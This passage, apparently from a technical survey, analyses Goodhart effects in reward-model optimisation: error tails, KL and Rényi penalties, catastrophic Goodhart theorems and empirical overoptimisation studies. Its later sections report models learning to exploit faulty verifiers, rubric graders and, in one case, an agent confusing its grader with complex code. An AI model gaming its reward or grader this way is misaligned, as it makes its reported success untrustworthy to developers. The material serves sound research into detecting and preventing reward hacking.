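With η = 1 and k = 2, average utility rises as selection tightens, peaking at about 1.8 when selection keeps 13 per cent of the options. It then falls, but is still positive, at about 0.14, when selection keeps 1 per cent. It follows the pattern given by the formula only from roughly that point.

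According to the formula, average utility falls faster as the threshold rises when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100 with η = 1, average utility is about 1/10,000 if k is 2 and about 1/1,000,000 if k is 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail makes the goal decline more quickly. But far fewer options pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. The share that passes has the same leading term as average utility, (η/m)^k, so under strong selection the two are roughly equal, whatever k is. For a given share, a lighter tail therefore makes almost no difference. If selection keeps one option in a million, average utility is about one millionth whether k is 2 or 3.

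### Unlimited harm with the same mean and variance

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that a designer cannot rule out harmful dependence just by checking that the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true utility.

In their example, true utility is never positive, and −u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Half the time, the error is a negative number that depends only on u. The rest of the time, it comes from a power law with a tail that falls as

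1/x^(3 + 1/(1−u)).

The exponent is 4 for the best options, which have a utility of 0, and approaches 3 as utility falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang adjust the other constants at each level of utility so that the error always has mean zero and the same variance. The changing exponent causes the harm by making very large errors slightly more likely for worse options.

As selection gets stronger, average true utility falls without limit. Options with very low utility are rare, but their errors have slightly thicker tails, which gives them an advantage that grows with the threshold and eventually outweighs their rarity. For a threshold m, the two effects balance at a utility of about −√(ln m).

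This decline is extremely slow. If the error has a variance of 1, keeping only one option in about 20 million lowers average utility from −1 to about −1.8. The theorem shows that no guarantee can be based on the error's conditional mean and variance alone, but in this example nobody could select strongly enough to do much damage.

### Weak, strong and benign

The two papers use the same names for different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the weak form as one where the correlation among top scorers vanishes, and the strong form as one where it turns negative. They also define an infinite form, in which expected utility falls without limit.

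Majka and El-Mhamdi put more weight on expected utility itself:

- **No Goodhart:** the correlation stays positive and expected utility tends to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation tends to zero, but expected utility still tends to its maximum.
- **Weak:** expected utility stays below some level that is lower than its maximum.
- **Strong:** expected utility tends to its minimum.

| Case | Average true utility under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
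|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal utility and error | grows without limit | weak | benign |
| Utility between 0 and 1, independent exponential error | levels off | weak | weak |
| Utility between 0 and 1, independent power-law error | returns to the base average | strong | weak |
| Exponential utility, larger errors on worse options | tends to its minimum | strong | strong |
| Jointly normal, expected utility −m/6 | falls without limit | infinite | strong |

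Kwa and colleagues call the result in the third row catastrophic, though it is no worse than a random pick. The later paper uses "strong Goodhart effect" to mean the worst attainable result.

The later definitions also overlap. With independent normal variables, the correlation among top scorers is always positive but tends to zero, so the case meets the formal conditions for both "no Goodhart" and "benign". Every strong case also meets the condition for a weak one.

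### Which dependence does harm

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, repeats the earlier finding that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error. When the error depends on the true utility, its tail alone does not determine the outcome.

Two proxies for a standard normal utility can differ only in which options have errors. The first proxy is exact for every option with positive utility. For an option with negative utility, its error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the size of that utility, so an option worth −3 has an error with a standard deviation of 3. The second proxy is exact for options with negative utility and has the same kind of error for options with positive utility. Across all options, the errors of the two proxies have the same light-tailed distribution, and both proxies have a correlation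 of 0.82 with true utility.

| Threshold | Average true utility, errors on bad options | Average true utility, errors on good options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | −3.6 | 3.1 |

At a threshold of 2, which keeps the top 2.5 per cent under the first proxy, errors on the bad options do little harm because few of those options reach it. At a threshold of 4, which keeps about one option in 7,000, most of the options that pass are bad ones with large errors. As the threshold t rises further, average utility falls roughly as −√t under the first proxy and rises roughly as √t under the second.

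The errors are therefore harmful when the largest overestimates occur where true utility is lowest. A designer cannot detect this pattern from the overall correlation or the overall distribution of errors, and would have to check separately how the proxy scores very bad options, especially how often it gives them very high scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a reason why this pattern might be common. The error is the score minus the true utility, so if scores stay within a moderate range but some options are extremely harmful, the largest positive errors must belong to the most harmful options. For example, if scores run from 0 to 10, only an option with a true utility of −990 or less can have an error of 1,000. Whether selection favours such options depends on how many of them score near the top. They describe this part of their argument as somewhat speculative.

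Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for ways to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that outputs with large errors are no worse than others. They also call for more research into why outputs with large errors tend to have low utility.

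## Optimising with a penalty for departing from a base policy

Instead of selecting by a threshold, developers who train language models from human feedback maximise the penalised score

E[û] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, gives three reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, encourages varied output, and keeps text coherent and on topic when people have judged only its style.

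The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. For that reason, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards regions where the reward model is accurate, instead of holding the policy near its starting point. But the KL penalty remains the most common safeguard, and how well it works depends on the tails of the error distribution.

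### The optimal policy

Let Z be the average of e^(û/β) under the base policy, and define a new policy by

π_β(x) = π₀(x) · e^(û(x)/β) / Z.

This multiplies each option's base probability by e^(û/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives û(x) = β ln Z + β ln(π_β(x)/π₀(x)). If we substitute this into the objective, we find that for any policy π

E_π[û] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

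A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π_β is the unique optimum whenever Z is finite, and the objective's highest value is β ln Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the change from the base policy to π_β as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the scores as evidence.

For the research funder's four proposals, the optimum changes with β as follows.

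| β | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | Average û | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 32% | 35% | 17% | 16% | 0.06 | 6.60 | 6.34 |
| 1 | 37% | 60% | 2% | 1% | 0.59 | 7.71 | 7.63 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1.35 | 8.00 | 7.01 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for the gains in average score and average true utility. The average score rises by β times the sum of KL(π_β‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π_β). Average true utility rises by the covariance, under the base policy, between u and the density ratio π_β/π₀. Optimisation therefore lowers true utility exactly when this covariance is negative, meaning that the options whose probability it raises most tend to be the worse ones.

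An error of e multiplies an option's weight by exp(e/β). At β = 1, proposal D's error of 3 makes its weight about 20 times what a correct score would give. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as β falls, which is true of the weights but not necessarily of the loss. If no error exceeds ε, the proof of the 2ε bound also works for the penalised objective, so π_β falls short of the best attainable E[u] − β · KL by at most 2ε for any β.

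The size of the scores matters here as well as their order. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, which record which of two responses a person preferred but not by how much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the error can therefore grow without limit even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly. They also prove that, if the models' errors average out to zero, averaging n bounded reward models narrows the gap between the result and that of the true reward in proportion to 1/√n.

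### How far a given divergence can raise the error

The objective never exceeds β ln Z, and this remains true if we replace û with any other quantity. Applied to the error, measured from its average under the base policy, it gives

E_π[e] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β ln E_π₀[e^(e/β)]

for every policy π and every β > 0. Here β is only a number in the inequality and need not be the penalty used in training.

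Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that E_π₀[e^(λe)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. A normal error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation. The right-hand side is then at most β · KL + σ²/(2β), and choosing β = σ/√(2·KL) gives

rise in average error ≤ σ√(2·KL).

A divergence of half a nat can therefore raise the average error by at most σ, and a divergence of 8 nats by at most 4σ. For example, if σ is 0.5 and training raises the average score by 3 at a divergence of 8 nats, the error accounts for at most 2 of this, so true utility has risen by at least 1. The bound holds even if the error depends on true utility.

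*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for the reward itself and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. If the reward's tails are somewhat heavier, like those of an exponential distribution, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

When the score is normally distributed, the optimal policy reaches the bound exactly. In that case, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a rise in reward of σ²/β, and so does the idea that reward grows with the square root of the divergence, which they say their formula disproves.

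### Large errors at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that no such bound holds when errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first (their Theorem 1).

To prove this, we pick a number c and a threshold t above c. Let F̄(t) be the base probability of an error above t, with errors measured from their mean. We multiply the probabilities of all errors above t by the same factor so that they add up to c/t, and scale the rest down so that the total stays 1.

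This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from errors that average less than 0 to errors that average more than t, so the mean rises by more than c − t · F̄(t). Since the original mean is finite, t · F̄(t) goes to zero as t grows, and the rise is at least c in the limit.

The density ratio takes only two values, one above t and one below, so the divergence is

KL = (c/t) ln[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))].

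The second term goes to zero. The first is at most (c/t) · (−ln F̄(t)), because c/t is below 1. A heavy tail eventually exceeds e^(−a·t) for every positive a, so −ln F̄(t) is eventually less than a·t and the first term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

The table uses the Pareto error from earlier, with F̄(t) = 1/t³ and a standard deviation of 0.87, and sets c to 10. The last column gives the largest rise that the same divergence allows for a normal error with σ = 1.

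| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | KL (nats) | Rise in average error | Largest rise, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.024 |

The proof guarantees a rise of about 10 in the average error, but the actual rise is 15 because Pareto errors above t average 1.5t. The rise can also grow while the divergence shrinks as t increases. If errors above t have a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, then at t = 10 billion the average error rises by 150, with a divergence of only 0.0000005 nats.

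Theorem 2 says that this cannot happen with light tails. A bounded divergence then allows only a bounded rise, which goes to zero with the divergence. It follows from the inequality above if E_π₀[e^(λe)] is finite for some positive λ. For an exponential error with mean 1, the divergences in the last two rows allow rises of 0.66 and 0.024. (Under the definition of light tails that Kwa and colleagues print, a tail that falls in ever wider jumps can count as light and still violate the theorem. Common distributions do not behave like this.)

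### From error values to next tokens

Theorem 1 is about the distribution of a single number, whereas a language model chooses one token after another. Theorem 3 connects the two, assuming that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text and that the score depends only on the finished text.

The proof raises the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and lowers the probability of every other text by another. Texts with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, so the divergence between the old and new distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The proof then constructs a policy that produces the new distribution over texts. At each step, the policy gives every possible next token its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

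For example, suppose that exactly one text scores above t. It has three tokens, and the base policy gives each a probability of 0.1 per cent after the tokens before it, so it produces the text once in a billion tries. To produce the text 1 per cent of the time, the new policy gives the first token a probability of 1.1 per cent, the second 91 per cent and the third 99.99 per cent. The last two changes are large, but they apply only after the first token, which remains rare. The divergence, summed over the three steps, is 0.15 nats, as in the table.

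The first assumption matters because a policy controls only its own choices. If the outcome also depended on dice, the policy could not make lucky rolls more frequent.

Corollary 1 combines these results for the case where true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed. There are then policies whose average score grows without limit while their divergence from the base policy goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their average true utility is in the limit no higher than the base policy's, so the error accounts for all of the extra score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, as they do for threshold selection, but here the result doesn't require the error to be independent of true utility.

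True utility may even fall far below its value under the base policy. If the texts that now appear 1 per cent of the time each had a true utility of −5,000, they would lower the average by 50. A small divergence rules this out only if the lower tail of true utility is also light. When true utility has a heavy upper tail, Theorem 1 applies to it too, so some policies with a tiny divergence raise it without limit. A limit on the KL divergence permits these policies as well as those that fail to raise true utility.

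### When the penalty is enough

Theorem 4 gives the opposite result for light tails. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's average true utility goes to infinity as β goes to zero. (The printed proof is circular, because its last step assumes that this average goes to infinity.)

There is a direct argument for tails that fall faster than every exponential. If p(u) and q(e) are the densities of utility and error under the base policy, then under the optimal policy their joint density is proportional to

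p(u) · q(e) · e^(û/β) = [p(u) · e^(u/β)] · [q(e) · e^(e/β)].

The two brackets separate, so true utility has the same distribution as if the optimiser had maximised u itself with the same β. For any level k, as β falls, the ratio of the probability that true utility is above k + 1 to the probability that it is below k grows at least as fast as e^(1/β). Average true utility therefore approaches its upper limit, or grows without bound if it has no upper limit.

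In the earlier example with good and worthless proposals and normally distributed error, the optimal policy picks a good proposal 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent at β = 0.25. These figures don't depend on the size of the error. But larger errors increase the divergence from the base policy at any given β, because part of that divergence only raises the average error.

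Exponential tails are light by the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, but the theorem fails for them. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(e/β) is finite only when β is above 1. Consider a policy that changes the error's mean from 1 to m, keeps its exponential shape and leaves true utility alone. Its divergence is m − 1 − ln m, so the error contributes

m − β(m − 1 − ln m)

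to the penalised objective. When β is 1 or less, this grows without limit as m increases. The objective then has no maximum, and there is no optimal policy to follow as β goes to zero.

The share of good proposals therefore approaches 73 per cent as β falls towards 1, and there is no optimum for β below 1. If utility is also exponential, with a mean of 0.5, its average under the optimal policy is 1/(2 − 1/β), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as β falls towards 1. Threshold selection levelled off at the same two values, 73 per cent and 1. With heavy-tailed error, Z is infinite at every β, so no penalty, however large, gives the objective a maximum.

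Independence also matters. In the jointly normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, the optimal policy changes average true utility by the covariance of u and û, divided by β. In the earlier example, this covariance was −1, so average true utility is −1/β and falls steadily as the penalty weakens, even though both tails are light.

### Would training find the harmful policies?

The theorems on heavy tails prove that harmful policies exist, but not that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family among many that score highly. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence both go to infinity, in which case true utility might rise too.

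The conclusions are more pessimistic for two other set-ups. In one, developers hold the divergence near a target by adjusting β. A policy can then use its limited divergence to improve ordinary responses or to produce responses with extreme errors more often. The more extreme the available errors are, the more producing them raises the score. For example, with a divergence of 0.15 nats, the average of a normally distributed utility with a standard deviation of 1 can rise by at most 0.55. Using the same divergence to make Pareto errors above a million more frequent raises the average error by about 6,400. An optimiser that maximises the sum of utility and error would therefore use almost none of the divergence to improve quality.

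In the other set-up, the objective applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average score before subtracting the divergence. Once the score is high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the optimiser improves the objective by reducing the divergence towards zero, which also returns true utility to its starting level.

To test whether this can happen in practice, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a proxy reward with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. The true utility was the score from an ordinary reward model, and the proxy added a term based on how often the word "the" appeared in the response. Training adjusted β to hold the divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy score exceeded a billion. Kwa and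 colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

This error was also unusually easy to find. Reinforcement learning trains on texts that the current policy produces, so a text with a probability of one in a billion will almost never come up. But a policy can reach a page full of "the" gradually, because each time it adds a few more, the score rises. The theorems require only that the extreme texts exist, even if training can't reach them gradually in this way.

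Training may not reach the optimum even when one exists. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average score attainable at each level of divergence from the base policy for a summarisation task and a safety task. PPO and GRPO, two standard training algorithms, gained only a fraction of that score, even with the best settings found in an extensive search. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every n they tried, up to 10,000. They measured only the proxy score, so their results don't show what happened to true utility.

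### Bounded and clipped scores

If text length is limited, a language model's scores have a maximum, so an optimal policy exists for every β and the average error is bounded.

But the resulting guarantee may be useless. Mroueh notes that when a reward lies between −B and B, its average can rise by at most B√(2·KL). If errors range from 0 to a million, we can subtract the midpoint and set B to 500,000. A divergence of 0.0003 nats then allows the average error to rise by up to about 12,000. Mroueh also points out that most reward models end in a linear layer, so their scores have no built-in limit.

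Developers can limit scores by clipping them, which raises any score below a chosen minimum to that minimum and lowers any score above a chosen maximum to that maximum. Under threshold selection, clipping only creates ties at the top. Under a KL penalty, it changes the optimal policy, because an option's probability depends on the size of its score. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.024.

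Clipping works well if true utility lies within the limits. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as a case where true utility exceeds them, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 500 on the other, while a second earns 0.5 every day. The first loses about 4 a day on average. If daily profits are clipped between −1 and 1, the first averages 0.98 and the second 0.5, so the optimiser chooses the strategy that loses money. Clipping removes the heavy tail from the proxy, but the error then includes everything that was removed.

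### Penalising large density ratios

Another remedy keeps the scores and changes the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas the Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm, so a few very large ratios affect it much more. As α approaches 1, it approaches the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), so the chi-squared penalty belongs to the same family.

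In the Pareto example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4. A limit on the Rényi divergence would therefore exclude the policies that Theorem 1 constructs. Best-of-n sampling also excludes them, because it makes no text more than n times as likely. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats, similar to the 0.15 nats of the policy with a threshold of 1,000, which makes some texts ten million times as likely.

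Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the rise in average score if the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails (those with θ below 1) but no power laws. The Pareto error here has a power-law tail, but its variance is finite, so the earlier chi-squared bound applies. These results limit how far the score or the error can rise, but they don't guarantee that true utility rises.

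They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the training score, and a larger one, not used in training, represented true utility. Since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not affect best-of-n sampling.

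With a KL penalty and these transformed scores, the larger model's ratings rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point, while the training score generally kept rising. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the ratings and the training score move together more consistently. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

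## What has been measured in reward models

Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors have opposite consequences, so it matters which kind real reward models make. Nobody can observe these errors directly without knowing the true utility, so researchers have instead studied the distribution of the models' scores, or used a larger model or an exact check in place of the true utility.

### The tails of two reward models

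Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a chat model.

They checked each set of scores with four plots: a histogram, one comparison with a normal distribution, one with an exponential distribution, and a plot of the Hill estimator. The Hill estimator uses only the highest scores to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should stabilise as the number of scores used changes.

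Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts did too, and their Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a truly heavy tail, but the Hill estimate fluctuated. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's texts because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than random tokens.

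They also searched for high-scoring texts with an algorithm that people normally use to find inputs that defeat a chat model's safeguards. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a divergence of

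0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score would be only 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.026 higher. (The printed calculation has sign errors, but these results are correct if the average is −0.33.) For the same divergence, a policy could keep only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's texts. If the scores are normal, that would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

This calculation covers only one text, but the harmful policies in the theorems make every text above a threshold more likely. Together, those texts may be far more probable than any one of them.

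### What a sample of scores leaves open

If one response in a million has a huge error, a sample of 16,000 responses has a 98 per cent chance of containing none. Yet, as calculated earlier, a policy could produce these responses 1 per cent of the time with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If each error were 1,000, the average error would rise by about 10.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for best-of-n sampling in *Whether or Where?*. If two reward models differ only in the quality of the responses they rank in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of utility. A defect in the top millionth therefore has almost no effect at n = 100 but can ruin the result when n is in the millions. In their simulations with errors drawn from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, results improved steadily up to n = 512. But that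 distribution is heavy-tailed, so strong enough selection must eventually lose all the gains.

A proxy score can also be light-tailed when its error is heavy-tailed. If a reward model gives an ordinary score to extremely harmful advice, the error is huge, but the distribution of scores doesn't show it. Kwa and colleagues accept that true utility and error could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is not, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. That seems reasonable if true utility is how much people like a text, but less so if it includes the consequences of acting on the text.

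### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises a learned reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and recorded the gold score.

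In every case the gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the formula equals α√KL − β·KL. The first term grows in the same way as the gain from selecting on a normally distributed utility, and the second subtracts a loss proportional to the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

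According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. If the score peaks at n = 150, for example, this happens at about n = 26 million. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Both formulas predict that losses grow without limit beyond that point, but this is an extrapolation.

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, α was the same for all sizes and β fell as the reward models grew. The peak gain is β·e^(α/β − 1), so reducing β from a third of α to a quarter of it doubles the peak. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. When Gao and colleagues used a larger policy, it gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

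The same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and finds that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well as Gao's formula, so these results aren't evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

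### Do penalties help?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with penalties, especially chi-squared ones, which they also found less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of strength. In some environments, they struggled to find any strength at which a penalty on action probabilities both prevented reward hacking and allowed a meaningful improvement. Since designers have to guess the strength, low sensitivity may matter more in practice than the best result each penalty can achieve.

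### Why does true reward fall?

These results are puzzling if reward models have light tails, because independent light-tailed errors should not make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues point out that with independent normal noise, the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score.

They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra length has stopped improving quality. Its errors are then largest on overlong answers, so the errors depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error depends on true utility, and suggest that a policy optimised for high error may produce features that are undesirable according to the true utility.

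They mention two other possibilities. A better search might still find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones do not. They say their Theorem 1 would straightforwardly explain the results in the second case.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score also fell under best-of-n, which cannot produce the policies in Theorem 1. Zhang and colleagues show that if the tail of the score falls like e^(−x^θ), best-of-n raises the average score at most roughly in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Heavy-tailed errors could still make the gold score rise and then fall, as they do under threshold selection. But if the errors were independent of true utility, the gold score would not fall below its starting level.

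One way to test whether a reward model's errors depend on true utility is to compare selecting a higher-scoring response with picking one at random. If selecting by score does worse, the errors cannot be independent of true utility, however heavy their tails are.

Gui and colleagues provide such a test. They rank the responses to each question by score and let Q(q) be the average true utility at quantile q, where q = 1 is the top. The average utility of the best of n is then

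∫₀¹ Q(q) · n·q^(n−1) dq.

At n = 64, about half the weight in this average falls on the top 1 per cent of responses. If the result gets worse as n grows, Q must fall somewhere, which means that some higher-scoring responses are worse than lower-scoring ones.

An analysis of public data covered 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, making 65 combinations. Each question had 32 responses. In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses did no worse than average. The other six were all in code generation. With Starling-7B, choosing the best-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random pick. InternLM2-7B lowered it by 17.1 points and Nemotron-340B by 7.6. With a fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, results were best when choosing between two programs and had fallen by 5.9 points when choosing among 32.

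In the three cases that did worse than a random pick, the errors must therefore depend on whether the program is correct. Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model that looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, though they tested it on chat text, not code.

Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures identified the cases in which a lower n would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the score tail was not a useful predictor, at 0.36. The quality of the top-scoring responses, measured on separate questions, reached 0.98, but a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses did almost as well, at 0.97.

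This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, describes the tail of each prompt's scores and uses it to analyse the risk of selecting high-scoring responses. Its measure differs from the one that did badly, and Gui and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly.

They also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each. When the models were given both the question and the answer, there was no statistically supported decline. When given only the answers, one model declined by 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256. That decline nearly disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the change in input format may have caused it.

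### Newer models and more data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192.

Their theory treats true utilities as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. It limits the gain from any policy with divergence K to

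σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the same as the earlier one for light tails. The limit from M arises because the data say nothing about responses that nobody has compared. If p is 1 per cent and M is 300,000, moving more than 8.7 nats from the base policy cannot raise this limit. The returns to data are also very low, since doubling a limit proportional to √(ln M) takes M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

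The measured peaks followed this pattern. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. A line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. These results are consistent with a light-tailed true utility, but they concern only the height of the peak, not the fall after it. Finding the peak also required the gold score, which a developer would not have.

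*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some gave only the verdict, while others reasoned first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

The judges that reasoned before judging agreed with the gold standard more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they trained worse story-writing models. In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. A model that learned from this judge rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that same point in training, a model that learned from the original, less accurate judge was rated 542.

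Accuracy on a fixed set of stories is an average over a base distribution, so it gives little information about errors on the new stories that training produces. But the gold model also output only verdicts, so other verdict-only judges may have shared some of its mistakes. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Graders that training learned to exploit

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that checks each answer. The score is then usually 1 or 0, so neither the score nor the error has a heavy tail.

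*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports results for two language models trained against a faulty verifier after learning from different mixtures of examples. Each training run used only 320 responses.

| Model | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Wrong, as a share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| First | After | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| Second | Before | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
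| Second | After | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

All five repetitions with the first model showed the same changes.

The figures imply that the verifier accepted practically every correct answer, so correct answers and accepted wrong ones earned the same reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would therefore make both more likely by the same factor on each question, and correctness would rise at any penalty strength. In training, however, correct answers almost disappeared. The loss must have come from how training shifted probability between equally rewarded answers, which theorems about optimal policies do not describe.

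Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites one study that argues that noisy verifiers may be tolerable and another that finds that systematic errors affect the outcome in ways their frequency does not predict. The difference between noise and systematic error resembles the difference between independent and dependent errors. The paper compares seven deliberately degraded verifiers with an exact one, so exploits can be identified in individual responses.

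Errors can also become more common as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded answers against lists of criteria, and a panel checked its decisions. The panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied, rising from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. These are conservative estimates. A test of the grader before training would have missed this increase. Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

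A simple fix can sometimes stop an agent from exploiting its grader. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which confused the language model that graded them. Adding a check on style stopped the exploit from working.
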